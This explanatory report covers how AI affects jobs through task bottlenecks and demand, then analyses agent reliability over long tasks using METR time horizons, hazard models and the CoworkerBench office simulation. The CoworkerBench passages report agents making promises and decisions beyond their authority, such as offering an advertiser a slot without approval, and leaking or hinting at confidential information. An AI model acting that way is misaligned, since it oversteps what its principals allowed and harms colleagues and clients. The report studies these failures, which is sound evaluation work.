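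Averages are still informative, though. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) compared job postings in the UK Civil Service before and after the release of ChatGPT. For a typical occupation, a one-standard-deviation increase in average exposure was associated with 10.4% fewer postings in the second year. Among occupations with the same average exposure, those whose exposure varied more across tasks tended to have more postings in every year. A possible explanation comes from a model by Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in which a technology that covers most of an occupation's tasks reduces demand for its workers, while one that covers only a few lets them spend more time on the rest.

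The postings are consistent with that account, but they don't show how workers used their time, and government departments may adopt AI differently from private firms. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) also finds that exposure to AI agents predicts slower growth in postings, even after controlling for older exposure measures. A better index would therefore keep average exposure and add its spread, the order of the tasks and the hours each task takes.

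### AT&T's switchboards

One task can hold up automation even when a machine for it already exists. Early telephone operators connected each call by hand. Mechanical switching dates from March 1889, but AT&T, which dominated the US telephone business for most of the 20th century, installed its first dial telephones only in November 1919. It replaced its last local operators, on California's Santa Catalina Island, in June 1978. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) examines why replacing the operators took nearly a century.

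Telephone operators made up more than half of AT&T's workforce in the 1920s, when it was the largest US employer. The company had built its equipment, prices, billing, accounting and customer service around them, so a new switch was of little use until much of the business had changed too. According to company records, AT&T already knew the limits of manual switching in the 1900s, when it was testing automatic equipment.

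Much of the later delay was economic. A network with 1,000 subscribers has about half a million possible pairs of callers, and one with 100,000 has about five billion. Automatic switching made this complexity manageable, so it paid off in big cities but offered much less in small towns. It spread as the equipment improved and local networks grew. Feigenbaum and Gross consider the Depression and the Second World War too short to explain the lag. They also argue that regulation rewarded AT&T for investing in equipment, although being a regulated monopoly might have weakened its interest in cutting costs.

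Unlike in the focus model, switching at AT&T was a bottleneck because so many other activities depended on it, and a test of the switch alone would have missed this. That dependence did not protect the operators forever. In a 2023 version of the study, Feigenbaum and Gross use census data from 1910 to 1940 to trace what happened when cities changed over. The number of operators fell sharply, while AT&T employed more electrical engineers, mechanics, managers and service inspectors. The new bottlenecks often benefited people who had not worked at the old one.

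Many technologies don't need this kind of reorganization. Farmers adopted hybrid corn quickly where it suited local conditions, without changing much else, and a store can send a robot to scan its shelves without redesigning the store. AT&T's experience is a better guide to AI that takes over a central part of a business than to AI that does a self-contained task.

### Does demand keep up?

In May 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that if AI automates 90% of a job, people will spend their time on the other 10%. Gans replies in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that the remainder could become a better job, or a smaller one that fewer people do. The outcome depends a lot on how much more customers buy when the product gets cheaper or better.

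Suppose productivity doubles and the price halves. If a 1% price cut raises sales by about 1.5%, sales grow by 183% and the industry needs 41% more workers. If it raises sales by only about 0.5%, sales grow by 41% and the industry needs 29% fewer workers. In both cases each worker has become more valuable in the sense of the focus effect. Imas gives the extreme example of a calculator factory with ten workers whose productivity rises tenfold. If customers want no more calculators than before, nine workers lose their jobs.

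Wages and employment can also move in opposite directions. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) compares accounting clerks with inventory clerks, two occupations in which computers took over routine tasks. Accounting clerks' wages rose by 39% while their employment fell by 32%. Inventory clerks' wages fell by 13% while their employment rose by 175%. Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to the tasks that remained. Accounting work became more specialized, so fewer people could do it, while inventory work became easier to enter. When the remaining tasks require expertise, the workers who stay can keep their pay even as the number of jobs falls.

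### Can the firm redesign the job?

Whether a worker keeps the remaining tasks also depends on whether the firm has to keep those tasks in one job. The economist Luis Garicano argues in Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* that employers pay for bundles of tasks, and that AI does the most damage where a task is easy to separate from its bundle. Booking flights was easy to separate from the rest of a travel agent's work. US travel agent employment is now more than 60% below its dot-com-era peak, although average weekly earnings at travel agencies have risen from 87% to 99% of the private-sector average since 2000.

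Bundles of tasks are harder to break up when nobody can predict which tasks a customer will need, when doing one task helps with another, or when someone has to take responsibility for the whole. An accountant who signs an audit is legally liable for it, even if software did most of the arithmetic. The US government projects that employment of accountants and auditors will grow by 5% over the decade to 2034, while employment of bookkeeping and accounting clerks will fall by 6%. This pattern fits Garicano's argument, but these are projections, and other differences between the occupations could explain it.

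Radiology is hard to explain in terms of tasks alone. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist quoted by Willison (2025), observes that the radiology workforce is growing even though he knows of no identified task at which radiologists beat AI. He suspects that people accept neat task lists mostly for jobs they don't know well. Legal responsibility might be the part of the job that the task list misses, or the list might leave out some tasks.

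However, firms can change which tasks they bundle into a job. A hospital that automates image reading could assign radiologists more consultations with physicians or hire a separate specialist to monitor the software. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) finds that a firm may keep the senior job but eliminate the less expert role that used to do the automated task. A forecast that covers only the senior job would miss that loss.

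Sometimes the setting in which people do the hard subtasks disappears. Cash machines reduced the number of tellers per bank branch, but this made branches cheaper, so banks opened more of them, and total teller employment rose for about 25 years. Dutt's *How to AI?* describes how mobile banking then helped to erode the branch. The tasks that cash machines couldn't do had kept tellers employed only while customers still came to a branch.

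### When the last bottleneck falls

A bottleneck task can protect a worker's job most strongly just before machines learn to do it. In the ten-task job, with quality limited to 1, suppose machines do nine tasks and a worker does the tenth perfectly. If the machines have a quality of 0.8, output is 0.13, and without the worker it would be zero. As the machines improve to 0.99, output rises to 0.91, but it would still be zero without the worker. If a machine then learns to do the tenth task at 0.99 too, replacing the worker lowers output by less than 0.01.

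*Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (Autor, 2026) describes a similar break for a whole economy. As long as some tasks need people, the output that one more worker adds grows as fast as total output. Once machines can do everything, an extra worker only saves some computing power, and that contribution stops growing. *AGI Scenarios* (2024) finds that wages can fall even before full automation if machines take over tasks faster than the economy accumulates capital.

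How soon a job reaches this point depends partly on how many core tasks it has. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) considers a job with τ core tasks, where machines can replace the worker only once they can do all τ. If machines can do a share β of all tasks, and the core tasks are an independent sample of them, the chance that machines can do the entire job is β^τ.

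| Share of tasks machines can do | Job with 2 core tasks | Job with 10 core tasks | Job with 20 core tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 90% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 98% | 90% | 82% |

The rise is steep for long jobs because the chances of success on each task compound, as they do when an agent has to finish a whole project. By the time machines can do most twenty-task jobs, they can do nearly all jobs with two core tasks. Real tasks are not independent, and if one missing ability blocks many of them, a single advance could let machines do a whole group of jobs at once.

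Imas adds that firms have a stronger reason to invest in automating jobs with few tasks. Suppose it costs $10 million to automate one task. The firm saves entire salaries if that task is the last one people do, but it still needs the workers if nineteen others remain. Imas therefore worries more about trucking and warehousing than about consulting. A reader commented on the essay that firms may put off automating a complex job until other companies have developed tools for nearly all of it, then invest in the last task and displace the workers very quickly.

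Kremer's waiter example showed that counting tasks is somewhat arbitrary. Driving a truck could count as one task or as dozens, including merging, reversing and braking on ice. The driver's job depends on whether a single system can learn them all well enough for a given route. By that measure, trucking can still have few tasks in Imas's sense, but a rare hard subtask, such as driving through a snowstorm, could keep people in the job for a long time.

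A sudden gain in capability also needn't cause sudden job losses everywhere. AT&T had a working automatic telephone system in Norfolk, Virginia, in 1919, but took nearly 60 more years to bring automatic service to Santa Catalina Island. Still, an operator in a city that switched early could lose her job long before national figures showed that the transition was complete.

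## Do an agent's errors multiply over a long task?

Compounding errors make jobs with many core tasks hard to automate, and they may also limit a single agent working through a long task. If the agent gets each step right with probability r, and the task has H steps, it finishes with probability r^H. At 99% per step, an agent finishes ten steps 90% of the time, a hundred steps 37% of the time and a thousand steps almost never. To finish a thousand steps half of the time, it would need a 99.93% chance of getting each step right.

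### Equal steps and independent errors

The formula r^H assumes that every step is equally hard and that an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at another. Either assumption can be wrong, which can make the result too high or too low.

If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right, independent of the other steps, it finishes 37% of hundred-step tasks. An agent with the same average finishes none of them if every task contains one step that it can't do and 99 that it always gets right. If the difficulty varies between tasks instead, the agent finishes more than 37%. For example, an agent that makes no errors on half of its tasks and gets 98% of steps right on the other half also averages 99% per step, but it finishes 57% of hundred-step tasks.

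The formula also underestimates the chance of success when errors cluster in a few runs, for example because they share a cause, or when the agent can go back and fix them.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known data on how agents' success changes with the length of a task. It measures a task's length by how long the task takes a person, and a model's time horizon is the length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed at a stated rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that an agent with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for two hours, because it is usually several times faster than a person on tasks it completes.

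Version 1.1 of METR's test suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR hires professionals with about five years of experience on average and times them on the tasks. They get the same instructions as the agents, and a program scores the results. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which a single very slow attempt affects less than it would an ordinary average. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR has no valid human times for 29% of the tasks and uses an expert's figure instead. The professionals know nothing about the project beforehand, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours of work for a new employee than for an experienced colleague.

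METR counts work as one task only if it can't easily be split into independent pieces. By this rule, a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times. An agent with a ten-hour horizon might still be very unlikely to get all thousand right.

METR then fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

- p(t) is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time t.
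- h is the 50% horizon, since p(t) is one half when t equals h.
- β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

p-horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For an 80% success rate, 1/p − 1 is one quarter. The 80% horizon is therefore a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1, and a sixteenth if β is 0.5.

The curve has only two adjustable parameters, so the 80% horizon isn't a fully separate measurement. METR points out that a model's 80% horizon can fall when the model improves on tasks it solves only 20% of the time, because the new successes flatten the whole curve. This can happen even if the model has become no worse at any task.

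### A half-life for agents

METR's original study, in March 2025, found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested a simple model of the results within each agent's range. An agent might have a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time, much as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. Its 50% horizon, T50, is then its half-life, and its success rate is

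p(t) = 2^(−t/T50)

Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate if success depends only on the total time the work would take a human, so that one 60-minute task is exactly as risky as six 10-minute tasks in a row. The steps don't have to be equal. Under this condition, an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

Under a constant hazard, the horizon at success rate p is T50 × ln(p)/ln(0.5), where T50 is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is then about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original study, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. That ratio of 0.25 is close to the 0.32 expected under a constant hazard, given the noise in the data. Ord judged that the constant-hazard curve fit METR's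 results about as well as the logistic curve, with one adjustable number instead of two, but did not test this formally.

The human results fit a constant hazard less well. People succeeded about half of the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard would leave them a 6% success rate at six hours and 0.4% at twelve, but they were still above 20% at twelve. Ord gives 6.25% as the twelve-hour prediction, but that is the six-hour figure, so the gap is wider than his figure implies. People may be better at repairing earlier mistakes. The same pattern would appear if each person had a constant hazard but skill varied, because the most skilled people would account for most of the successes on long tasks.

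Differences between tasks can also produce this effect, as Ord notes. Suppose an agent's half-life is one hour on half of all tasks and sixteen hours on the other half. It succeeds on about 50% of three-hour tasks. If all tasks shared one constant hazard, it would succeed on 25% of six-hour tasks, but it manages 39% because it still completes most of the easier ones. The hazard therefore appears to fall as tasks get longer, even though it is constant within each task.

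### A hazard that changes

A Weibull curve lets the hazard rise or fall:

p(t) = e^(−(t/λ)^k)

The number λ sets the time scale, and k determines whether the hazard stays constant (k = 1), rises with time (k > 1) or falls (k < 1). In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a reanalysis of METR's data put k below 1 for every AI model. The value of k was about 0.6 for most models and about 0.37 for people. Newer models had a lower hazard overall, but k barely changed over the years.

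With k at 0.6, an agent succeeds on 35% of tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon, compared with 25% under a constant hazard. But it does worse on short tasks, so its 99% horizon is about 1/1,200 of its 50% horizon instead of 1/70.

The reanalysis compares success rates on tasks of different lengths, but doesn't track when an agent goes wrong within a task. A mixture of easy and hard tasks could therefore produce a k below 1 even if no agent becomes less likely to fail as it works.

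### How the choice of curve changes the horizon

In March 2026 METR examined how much its estimates depend on the statistical method. Claude Opus 4.6 then had the longest time horizon, 11 hours 59 minutes at a 50% success rate and roughly 1 hour 10 minutes at 80%. Few of the roughly 230 tasks in the suite were hard enough to test it.

The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them. The fitting method heavily penalizes confident predictions that turn out wrong, so a few of these failures flatten the entire curve. To show the effect, METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changed results were strictly better, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than 2 hours.

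METR also tried other curves, including a Weibull curve, a logistic curve that never rises above 99.5%, and one with the same slope for every model. The estimates for Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% and about 2 at 80%. The shared-slope version best predicted results on groups of tasks that METR had left out of the fit.

The human times are noisy too. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert guesses fall within a factor of four. But it considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. Leaving out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the suite, cut Opus 4.6's 50% horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because the model had done very well on a few research-engineering problems among them.

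### Eleven seconds or ten minutes

The choice of curve matters far more at success rates well above 80%, which many uses of agents need. If an agent has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 1 hour, close to the figures for Opus 4.6, then 1/β for the logistic curve is ln(12)/ln(4), or 1.79. The logistic curve gives a 99% horizon of 12 hours × (1/99)^1.79, or about 11 seconds. A constant hazard with the same 50% horizon gives about 10 minutes.

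| Curve, with a 50% horizon of 12 hours | 80% horizon | 90% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 24-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1 hour | 14 minutes | 11 seconds | 40% |
| Weibull with the same 80% horizon | 1 hour | 12 minutes | 4 seconds | 39% |
| Weibull with k = 0.6 | 1 hour 49 minutes | 31 minutes | 37 seconds | 35% |
| Constant hazard | 3 hours 52 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes | 10 minutes | 25% |

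The logistic estimate of the 99% horizon is also sensitive to small changes in its inputs. It rises from 11 seconds to 19 if the 80% horizon is 1 hour 10 minutes. It rises to almost 4 minutes if the 50% horizon is 9 hours and the 80% horizon is 2 hours, which is roughly what METR got after it removed the failures on short tasks. A few failures on tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes can therefore change the 99% horizon about twentyfold.

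A constant hazard rate predicts an 80% horizon of nearly 4 hours for Opus 4.6. That is well above any of METR's estimates, which is a reason to doubt that the hazard rate is constant for that model. But a curve that fits well between 50% and 80% success can still be wrong at 99%. Ord reports that the logistic curve fits METR's data slightly better than the Weibull, though the Weibull's 99% horizon can be one twentieth as long as the logistic's. He concludes that nobody knows which curve is right at that level.

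METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. It estimates that it would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of lengths, which is more than its whole suite contains. Many would have to be very short, and short tasks are hard to design and to time people on. The share of faulty tasks would also have to be far below 1%. If 2% were impossible because of a broken scoring program, no model could score above 98%, and every model would have a 99% horizon of zero. METR expects the 99% horizon to grow about as fast as the 50% and 80% horizons, because those two have grown at similar rates. A firm could use that to estimate how fast the 99% horizon is growing, but not whether it is currently seconds or minutes long.

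### Messier work and newer models

METR's tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, which much real work lacks. Its original study found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and later work found that they scored substantially lower when METR judged their work holistically instead of with automated tests. Horizons also differ greatly between fields. METR found that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision than for software tasks, partly because the models perceived screens poorly.

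Companies have begun to estimate horizons for their own staff's work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such data with METR-style estimates and finds that the 80% horizon is 33 times shorter inside OpenAI and 41 times shorter inside Google. The longer figures are extrapolated from a separate index of AI capabilities, not measured by METR, so the ratios partly reflect errors in the extrapolation.

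METR's original tasks are too easy to measure the newest models well. METR estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its task suite couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

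In November 2026 METR released *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a new assessment by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues that uses much longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review report, describes continued exponential growth in some abilities but weaker results on tasks that require judgment. For example, when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

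The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

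### After the first mistake

A time horizon depends only on whether an agent succeeded. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,518 runs step by step to see how they go wrong. Most came from Terminal-Bench, where agents work in a computer's command line, and the rest from software repairs and biological data analysis. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run. A step counted as a mistake only if it was wrong given the evidence the agent had at that point, so bad luck didn't count. The researchers had labels for every step of the Terminal-Bench and software repair runs, and language models sorted the 6,967 mistakes in those runs into types.

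After a first mistake, agents went on to solve the task in only 30.5% of runs. In 38.5%, they never noticed the mistake. When they noticed, it was usually because the computer returned an error message. When nothing was visibly broken, they caught the mistake about one time in seven.

Recovery rates differed widely between fields. Software-engineering agents overlooked their first mistake 76% of the time but still solved the task 72% of the time, because tests exposed the error and later confirmed the repair. Agents on Terminal-Bench usually noticed that something was wrong, yet they solved the task only 19% of the time. The overall recovery rate of 30.5% is much closer to the Terminal-Bench figure because nearly three quarters of the runs came from that benchmark.

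Mistakes also came in clusters. A software-engineering agent got the next step wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. The table below uses these rates to estimate how often a run of average length would succeed. The row for r^H uses the average error rate over all steps, about 4.8% for software engineering and 11.2% for Terminal-Bench.

| | Software engineering | Terminal-Bench |
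|---|---|---|
| Next step wrong after a correct step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Next step wrong after a wrong step | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Average steps in a run | 28 | 33 |
| Task solved despite a first mistake | 72% | 19% |
| Success predicted by r^H | 25% | 2% |
| Runs expected to contain no mistake | 43% | 17% |
| Expected success, counting recoveries | 84% | 32% |

In software engineering, clustering raises the expected share of flawless runs from 25% to 43%, and recovery from mistakes roughly doubles that. The bottom row is probably too high, because it assumes that every run without a first mistake succeeds, but Rahman and colleagues found no single turning point in about 43% of failed runs, where problems built up gradually. Mistakes may cluster for two reasons. A wrong step can mislead the agent at the next one, and some tasks are hard throughout, so their runs would contain many mistakes even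 if no mistake led to another.

Better checking could raise the recovery rate, but mistakes are hard to find. Six leading language models identified the first mistake in a run in less than a third of cases in either field. A much smaller model that Rahman and colleagues trained for this purpose did better. When it chose among several runs of the same task, success on Terminal-Bench rose from 81.8% to 90.2%.

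### Do agents get worse as they go?

Some researchers believe that success falls even faster than r^H. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) ran ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, for 23,392 attempts in total. With the simpler of two agent setups, average success was 76% on tasks that take a person up to 5 minutes, 60% on tasks of 5 to 30 minutes, 51% on tasks of 30 minutes to 2 hours, and 52% on longer tasks.

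Khanal and colleagues argue that this decline is too steep for independent errors. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of the shortest tasks. If tasks of half an hour to two hours have four times as many steps, r^H predicts a success rate of 33%, but the actual rate was 22%. For DeepSeek V3, one of the strongest models in the study, the same calculation predicts 74%, and the actual rate was 85%. The fourfold increase is also an assumption, and the number of steps depends on the kind of task. Some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes need only 4 to 8 actions from an agent, while software tasks of that length need 15 to 25. With partial credit, scores on software tasks fell by half from the shortest to the longest group, while scores on document tasks barely changed.

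Khanal and colleagues attribute the steep declines to errors that persist once made. But errors that cluster in the same runs leave more runs free of mistakes, so clustering alone can't push success over H steps below r^H, where r is the average success rate per step. A likelier explanation is that the longer tasks contain harder steps. For GLM-4.5 Air, the share of runs that ended before the agent completed the first subtask rose from 1% on the shortest tasks to 25% on the longest. The researchers had arranged the subtasks from easiest to hardest, so many of these runs failed near the beginning rather than after a long build-up of errors.

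*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) controlled the number of steps directly. Nine models, mostly small or older ones, did artificial tasks such as keeping track of account balances or following a hidden chain of links. Across 10,664 runs, r^H described the decline better than a straight line or a sudden drop in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In one exception, Qwen2.5-72B always followed a chain of four links and followed a chain of eight 87% of the time. From those results, r^H predicts about 76% success with sixteen links, but the model succeeded only 13% of the time.

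In Mittal's long runs, the share of correct steps fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. Mittal concludes that the hazard rises as an agent works. However, these averages include runs that had already gone wrong, and agents seldom recovered. An agent that has lost track of a balance will keep reporting wrong balances, so accuracy can fall over a run even if an agent that is still on track is no more likely to make a new mistake at step 30 than at step 3. Rahman and colleagues' results fit this explanation. New mistakes made up 58% of all mistakes in the first third of a run and 39% in the last, and the rest followed from earlier ones.

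Mittal's forecasts for real benchmarks are less reliable than the experiments. From an average per-step success rate of 0.61, Mittal projects 42% success on eight-step tasks, but the formula gives 0.61^8, or about 2%.

### Steady hazard, acceleration or a few hard steps?

Repeated attempts at the same task can help distinguish a constant risk of failure throughout the task from a single hard step. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR reports that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on every task, only about 3% of the tasks would have had the same outcome across six attempts. At least on the two thirds with consistent outcomes, GPT-5 therefore resembles an agent that always solves some hard subtasks and never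 solves others.

Task length also matters less than it would under a constant hazard, meaning the same chance of failure in each minute of a task. At that constant rate, an agent that succeeds on 90% of 3-minute tasks would succeed on only 35% of 30-minute tasks. Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed METR's data on 26 AI models, using a flexible curve instead of a straight line to relate a task's difficulty to the time it takes humans. They found that difficulty for the models hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rose steadily. The flexible curve also predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's logistic curve.

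The number of steps an agent can manage also depends on the kind of work. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened tasks in four domains by adding steps. An agent controlling a simulated robot could reliably move one block but fail completely when a task needed three moves in a row, while agents on the web handled similar numbers of steps.

The evidence favors the explanation that agents fail at a few hard steps and recover poorly where their surroundings give little useful feedback. A steady hazard conveniently summarizes the average over many tasks but describes individual tasks badly. The evidence that errors accelerate within a run is weaker, since most of the apparent worsening could come from mistakes the agent never repaired. The artificial tasks are a partial exception, because some models hit a sudden limit on them even though every step was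 of the same kind.

A more direct test would be to run the same long task many times and record where each run first goes wrong. If the risk of error were constant throughout the task, the first mistakes would be spread along it, but if one step were especially hard, they would cluster at that step. In Rahman and colleagues' data, the first mistakes occur at widely varying points, but the runs come from many different tasks, and the hard step could come at a different point in each.

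## Are failures concentrated in a few kinds of subtask?

An agent's failures might nearly all come from one kind of subtask, or they might be spread thinly over everything it does. A score that only counts finished tasks can't distinguish the two. Some benchmarks grade several requirements within each task, which shows where the agent went wrong. The most detailed is CoworkerBench, which Mercor released in November 2026. It simulates a workday in an office job.

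The benchmark is built around a distinction between technical and organizational difficulty. *Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) defines a task's technical difficulty as what remains once the worker has the goal, the information and the authority to act. Organizational difficulty comes from having to get those things from other people. After a merger, for example, someone in human resources may need to determine the official start dates of a group of employees. The calculation is trivial, but the answer may depend on a handbook, a merger agreement, an outside consultant and former employees, which may conflict. Of 522 prominent benchmarks, only 118 (23%) claimed to test any organizational side of work, and colleagues were nearly absent from them.

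### A simulated workday

*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 workdays in 60 occupations, from customer service to auditing. The agent starts with no assigned task, only a job title, an email address and a folder of standing material such as the company handbook. Work is already in the inbox or arrives during the day by mail, chat and calendar. Language models play 482 coworkers with their own roles, authority and goals. A coworker acts only when something the agent does reaches them or when a script calls on them. Each agent turn takes 30 simulated seconds, so a fast model has no advantage in meeting deadlines.

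The workdays include 566 checks, each covering one thing the agent must do or, in 28.6% of cases, must not do. An agent passes a day only if it passes every check for that day. A language model grades the checks and must quote its evidence. Before using a task, the researchers confirmed that a reference workday passed all of its checks and that deliberately wrong versions, about seven per task, failed the checks aimed at them. They then tested eleven models, most at two levels of reasoning effort, which made 20 configurations. Each configuration ran every workday three times.

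Fifty-four business and finance professionals also took the agent's place, working 254 days on 36 of the tasks. They rated the days' realism 3.8 out of 5 on average. They explained why they had missed 286 checks, and said they would or probably would have met 204 of those in their own jobs.

### The advertiser's replacement slot

In one task, the agent is the programming director of a television station. Network news coverage displaces a local football show, and an advertiser writes to ask whether the show will still air at 9:00, because a booster club is gathering to watch it. The agent has to fix the listings, send a new schedule to the department that places the ads, keep the control room and newsroom informed, and answer the advertiser. It must not offer her a specific replacement time until the sales manager agrees in writing. It could have learned this rule from the advertiser's contract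 in its files.

GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest reasoning effort, the best agent in the study, worked through this day three times. It passed all twelve checks in one run, and in another it failed only the check against offering a slot without approval. In the remaining run it passed nine. It also offered a slot without approval in that run, never sent the advertiser a required update, and gave colleagues a plan that cut into the news without the news director's agreement. It later told the advertiser that no replacement date was confirmed, but she had already replied as if the slot were available.

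Over the three runs, the agent passed 32 of 36 checks, or 89%, but it passed only one day in three. Writing the email was easy, and the hard subtask was recognizing that somebody else had to make the decision.

### Which checks agents fail

Across the eleven models, agents passed 92.8% of technical checks and 69.7% of organizational ones. They did worst on the organizational checks that require discretion and fairness, such as keeping a confidence or raising a colleague's mistake in private. The failure shares in the table are rough estimates based on the pass rates and the number of checks of each kind.

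| Kind of check | Share of checks | Passed, average model | Share of failures | Passed, three strongest configurations | Share of their failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 42% | 92.8% | 16% | 96.1% | 17% |
| Organizational, other | 45% | 76.3% | 57% | 89.2% | 49% |
| Discretion and fairness | 13% | 61.3% | 27% | 74.1% | 34% |

Failures are therefore concentrated, but not in one small category. Discretion accounts for about twice its proportional share of failures on average, and more among the strongest configurations. The other organizational checks still produce the most failures in total.

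Barres and colleagues chose everyday work with low technical difficulty, which partly explains the size of the gap between technical and organizational checks. The gap therefore can't show that organizational subtasks are harder than technical ones in offices generally, but it does show that competence at routine technical work doesn't carry over to organizational work. On failed days that had both kinds of check, the three strongest configurations had passed every technical check 79% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra passed all of a day's technical checks in 93% of runs and all of the organizational checks in 71%, so perfect technical work would raise its success rate on whole days only from 68.2% to around 71%.

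Prohibitions make up 29% of the checks but 51% of those that GPT-6.2 Astra failed. Giving models more reasoning effort reduced failures to do what was required by 30%, but violations of prohibitions by only 10%. From the three weakest configurations to the three strongest, the rate of work left undone fell 5.4-fold, while decisions and promises beyond the agent's authority fell 2.4-fold and leaks of private information fell 1.7-fold. In the most common failure of discretion, the agent declined to share a secret but hinted at it while declining.

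### Which workdays agents fail

Repeated runs provide a separate test of whether failures are concentrated. GPT-6.2 Astra passed 68.2% of single runs. If every day were equally hard for it and the runs were independent, it would pass all three runs on 31.7% of days (0.682^3) and fail all three on 3.2% (0.318^3). On the 94 days with three graded runs, it passed all three on 50.0% of days and failed all three on 16.0%, five times the expected share.

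The table applies the same test to five models at their highest reasoning effort.

| Model | Single runs passed | Passed all three: expected | Passed all three: actual | Passed none: expected | Passed none: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 68.2% | 31.7% | 50.0% | 3.2% | 16.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.3% | 18.8% | 36.0% | 7.8% | 19.0% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 55.3% | 16.9% | 40.0% | 8.9% | 31.0% |
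| GPT-6 Astra | 50.0% | 12.5% | 40.0% | 12.5% | 39.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0% | 10.4% | 24.0% | 14.9% | 29.0% |

All five agents fail in clusters, but to different degrees. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 are three points apart on single runs, but GPT-6 Astra passes 40% of the days on every run and Claude Opus 5.5 only 24%. An employer who could tell in advance which days suit the agent would get much more out of GPT-6 Astra than out of Claude Opus 5.5.

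The clustering is far from complete. On about a third of the days, GPT-6.2 Astra passed in some runs and failed in others, as in the television example. On half of these days, at least one failed run broke a prohibition. Two runs on the same day had the same outcome 77% of the time, roughly halfway between the 57% expected by chance and perfect agreement.

Which days are hard also depends partly on the model. Only one of the 100 days was passed at least once by every configuration, and only one was never passed by any. Barres and colleagues attribute 24% of the variation in pass rates to differences in how hard the days were for all models, 18% to differences in overall strength between models, and 21% to chance. The largest share, 37%, came from particular models doing unusually well or badly on particular days. A firm that switches models may therefore find that different tasks are hard,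 and a list of the old model's failures would be only a partial guide to them.

Adding other models does little to cover one model's weak spots. One run each from the three best models passed 85.4% of the days at least once, compared with 84.0% for three runs of GPT-6.2 Astra alone.

### Confidences and general capability

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines dozens of benchmarks into one number per model. Across nine models, it correlates strongly (0.93) with the overall CoworkerBench score, measured as the share of single runs passed.

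The correlation is much weaker for checks that require keeping something confidential. The researchers separated out 36 such checks and compared 15 models, including six older ones. The index correlated with the pass rate on these checks at only r = 0.30, compared with r = 0.87 for all the others. A linear fit to the index therefore accounts for about 9% of the variance between models on the confidentiality checks and 76% on the rest.

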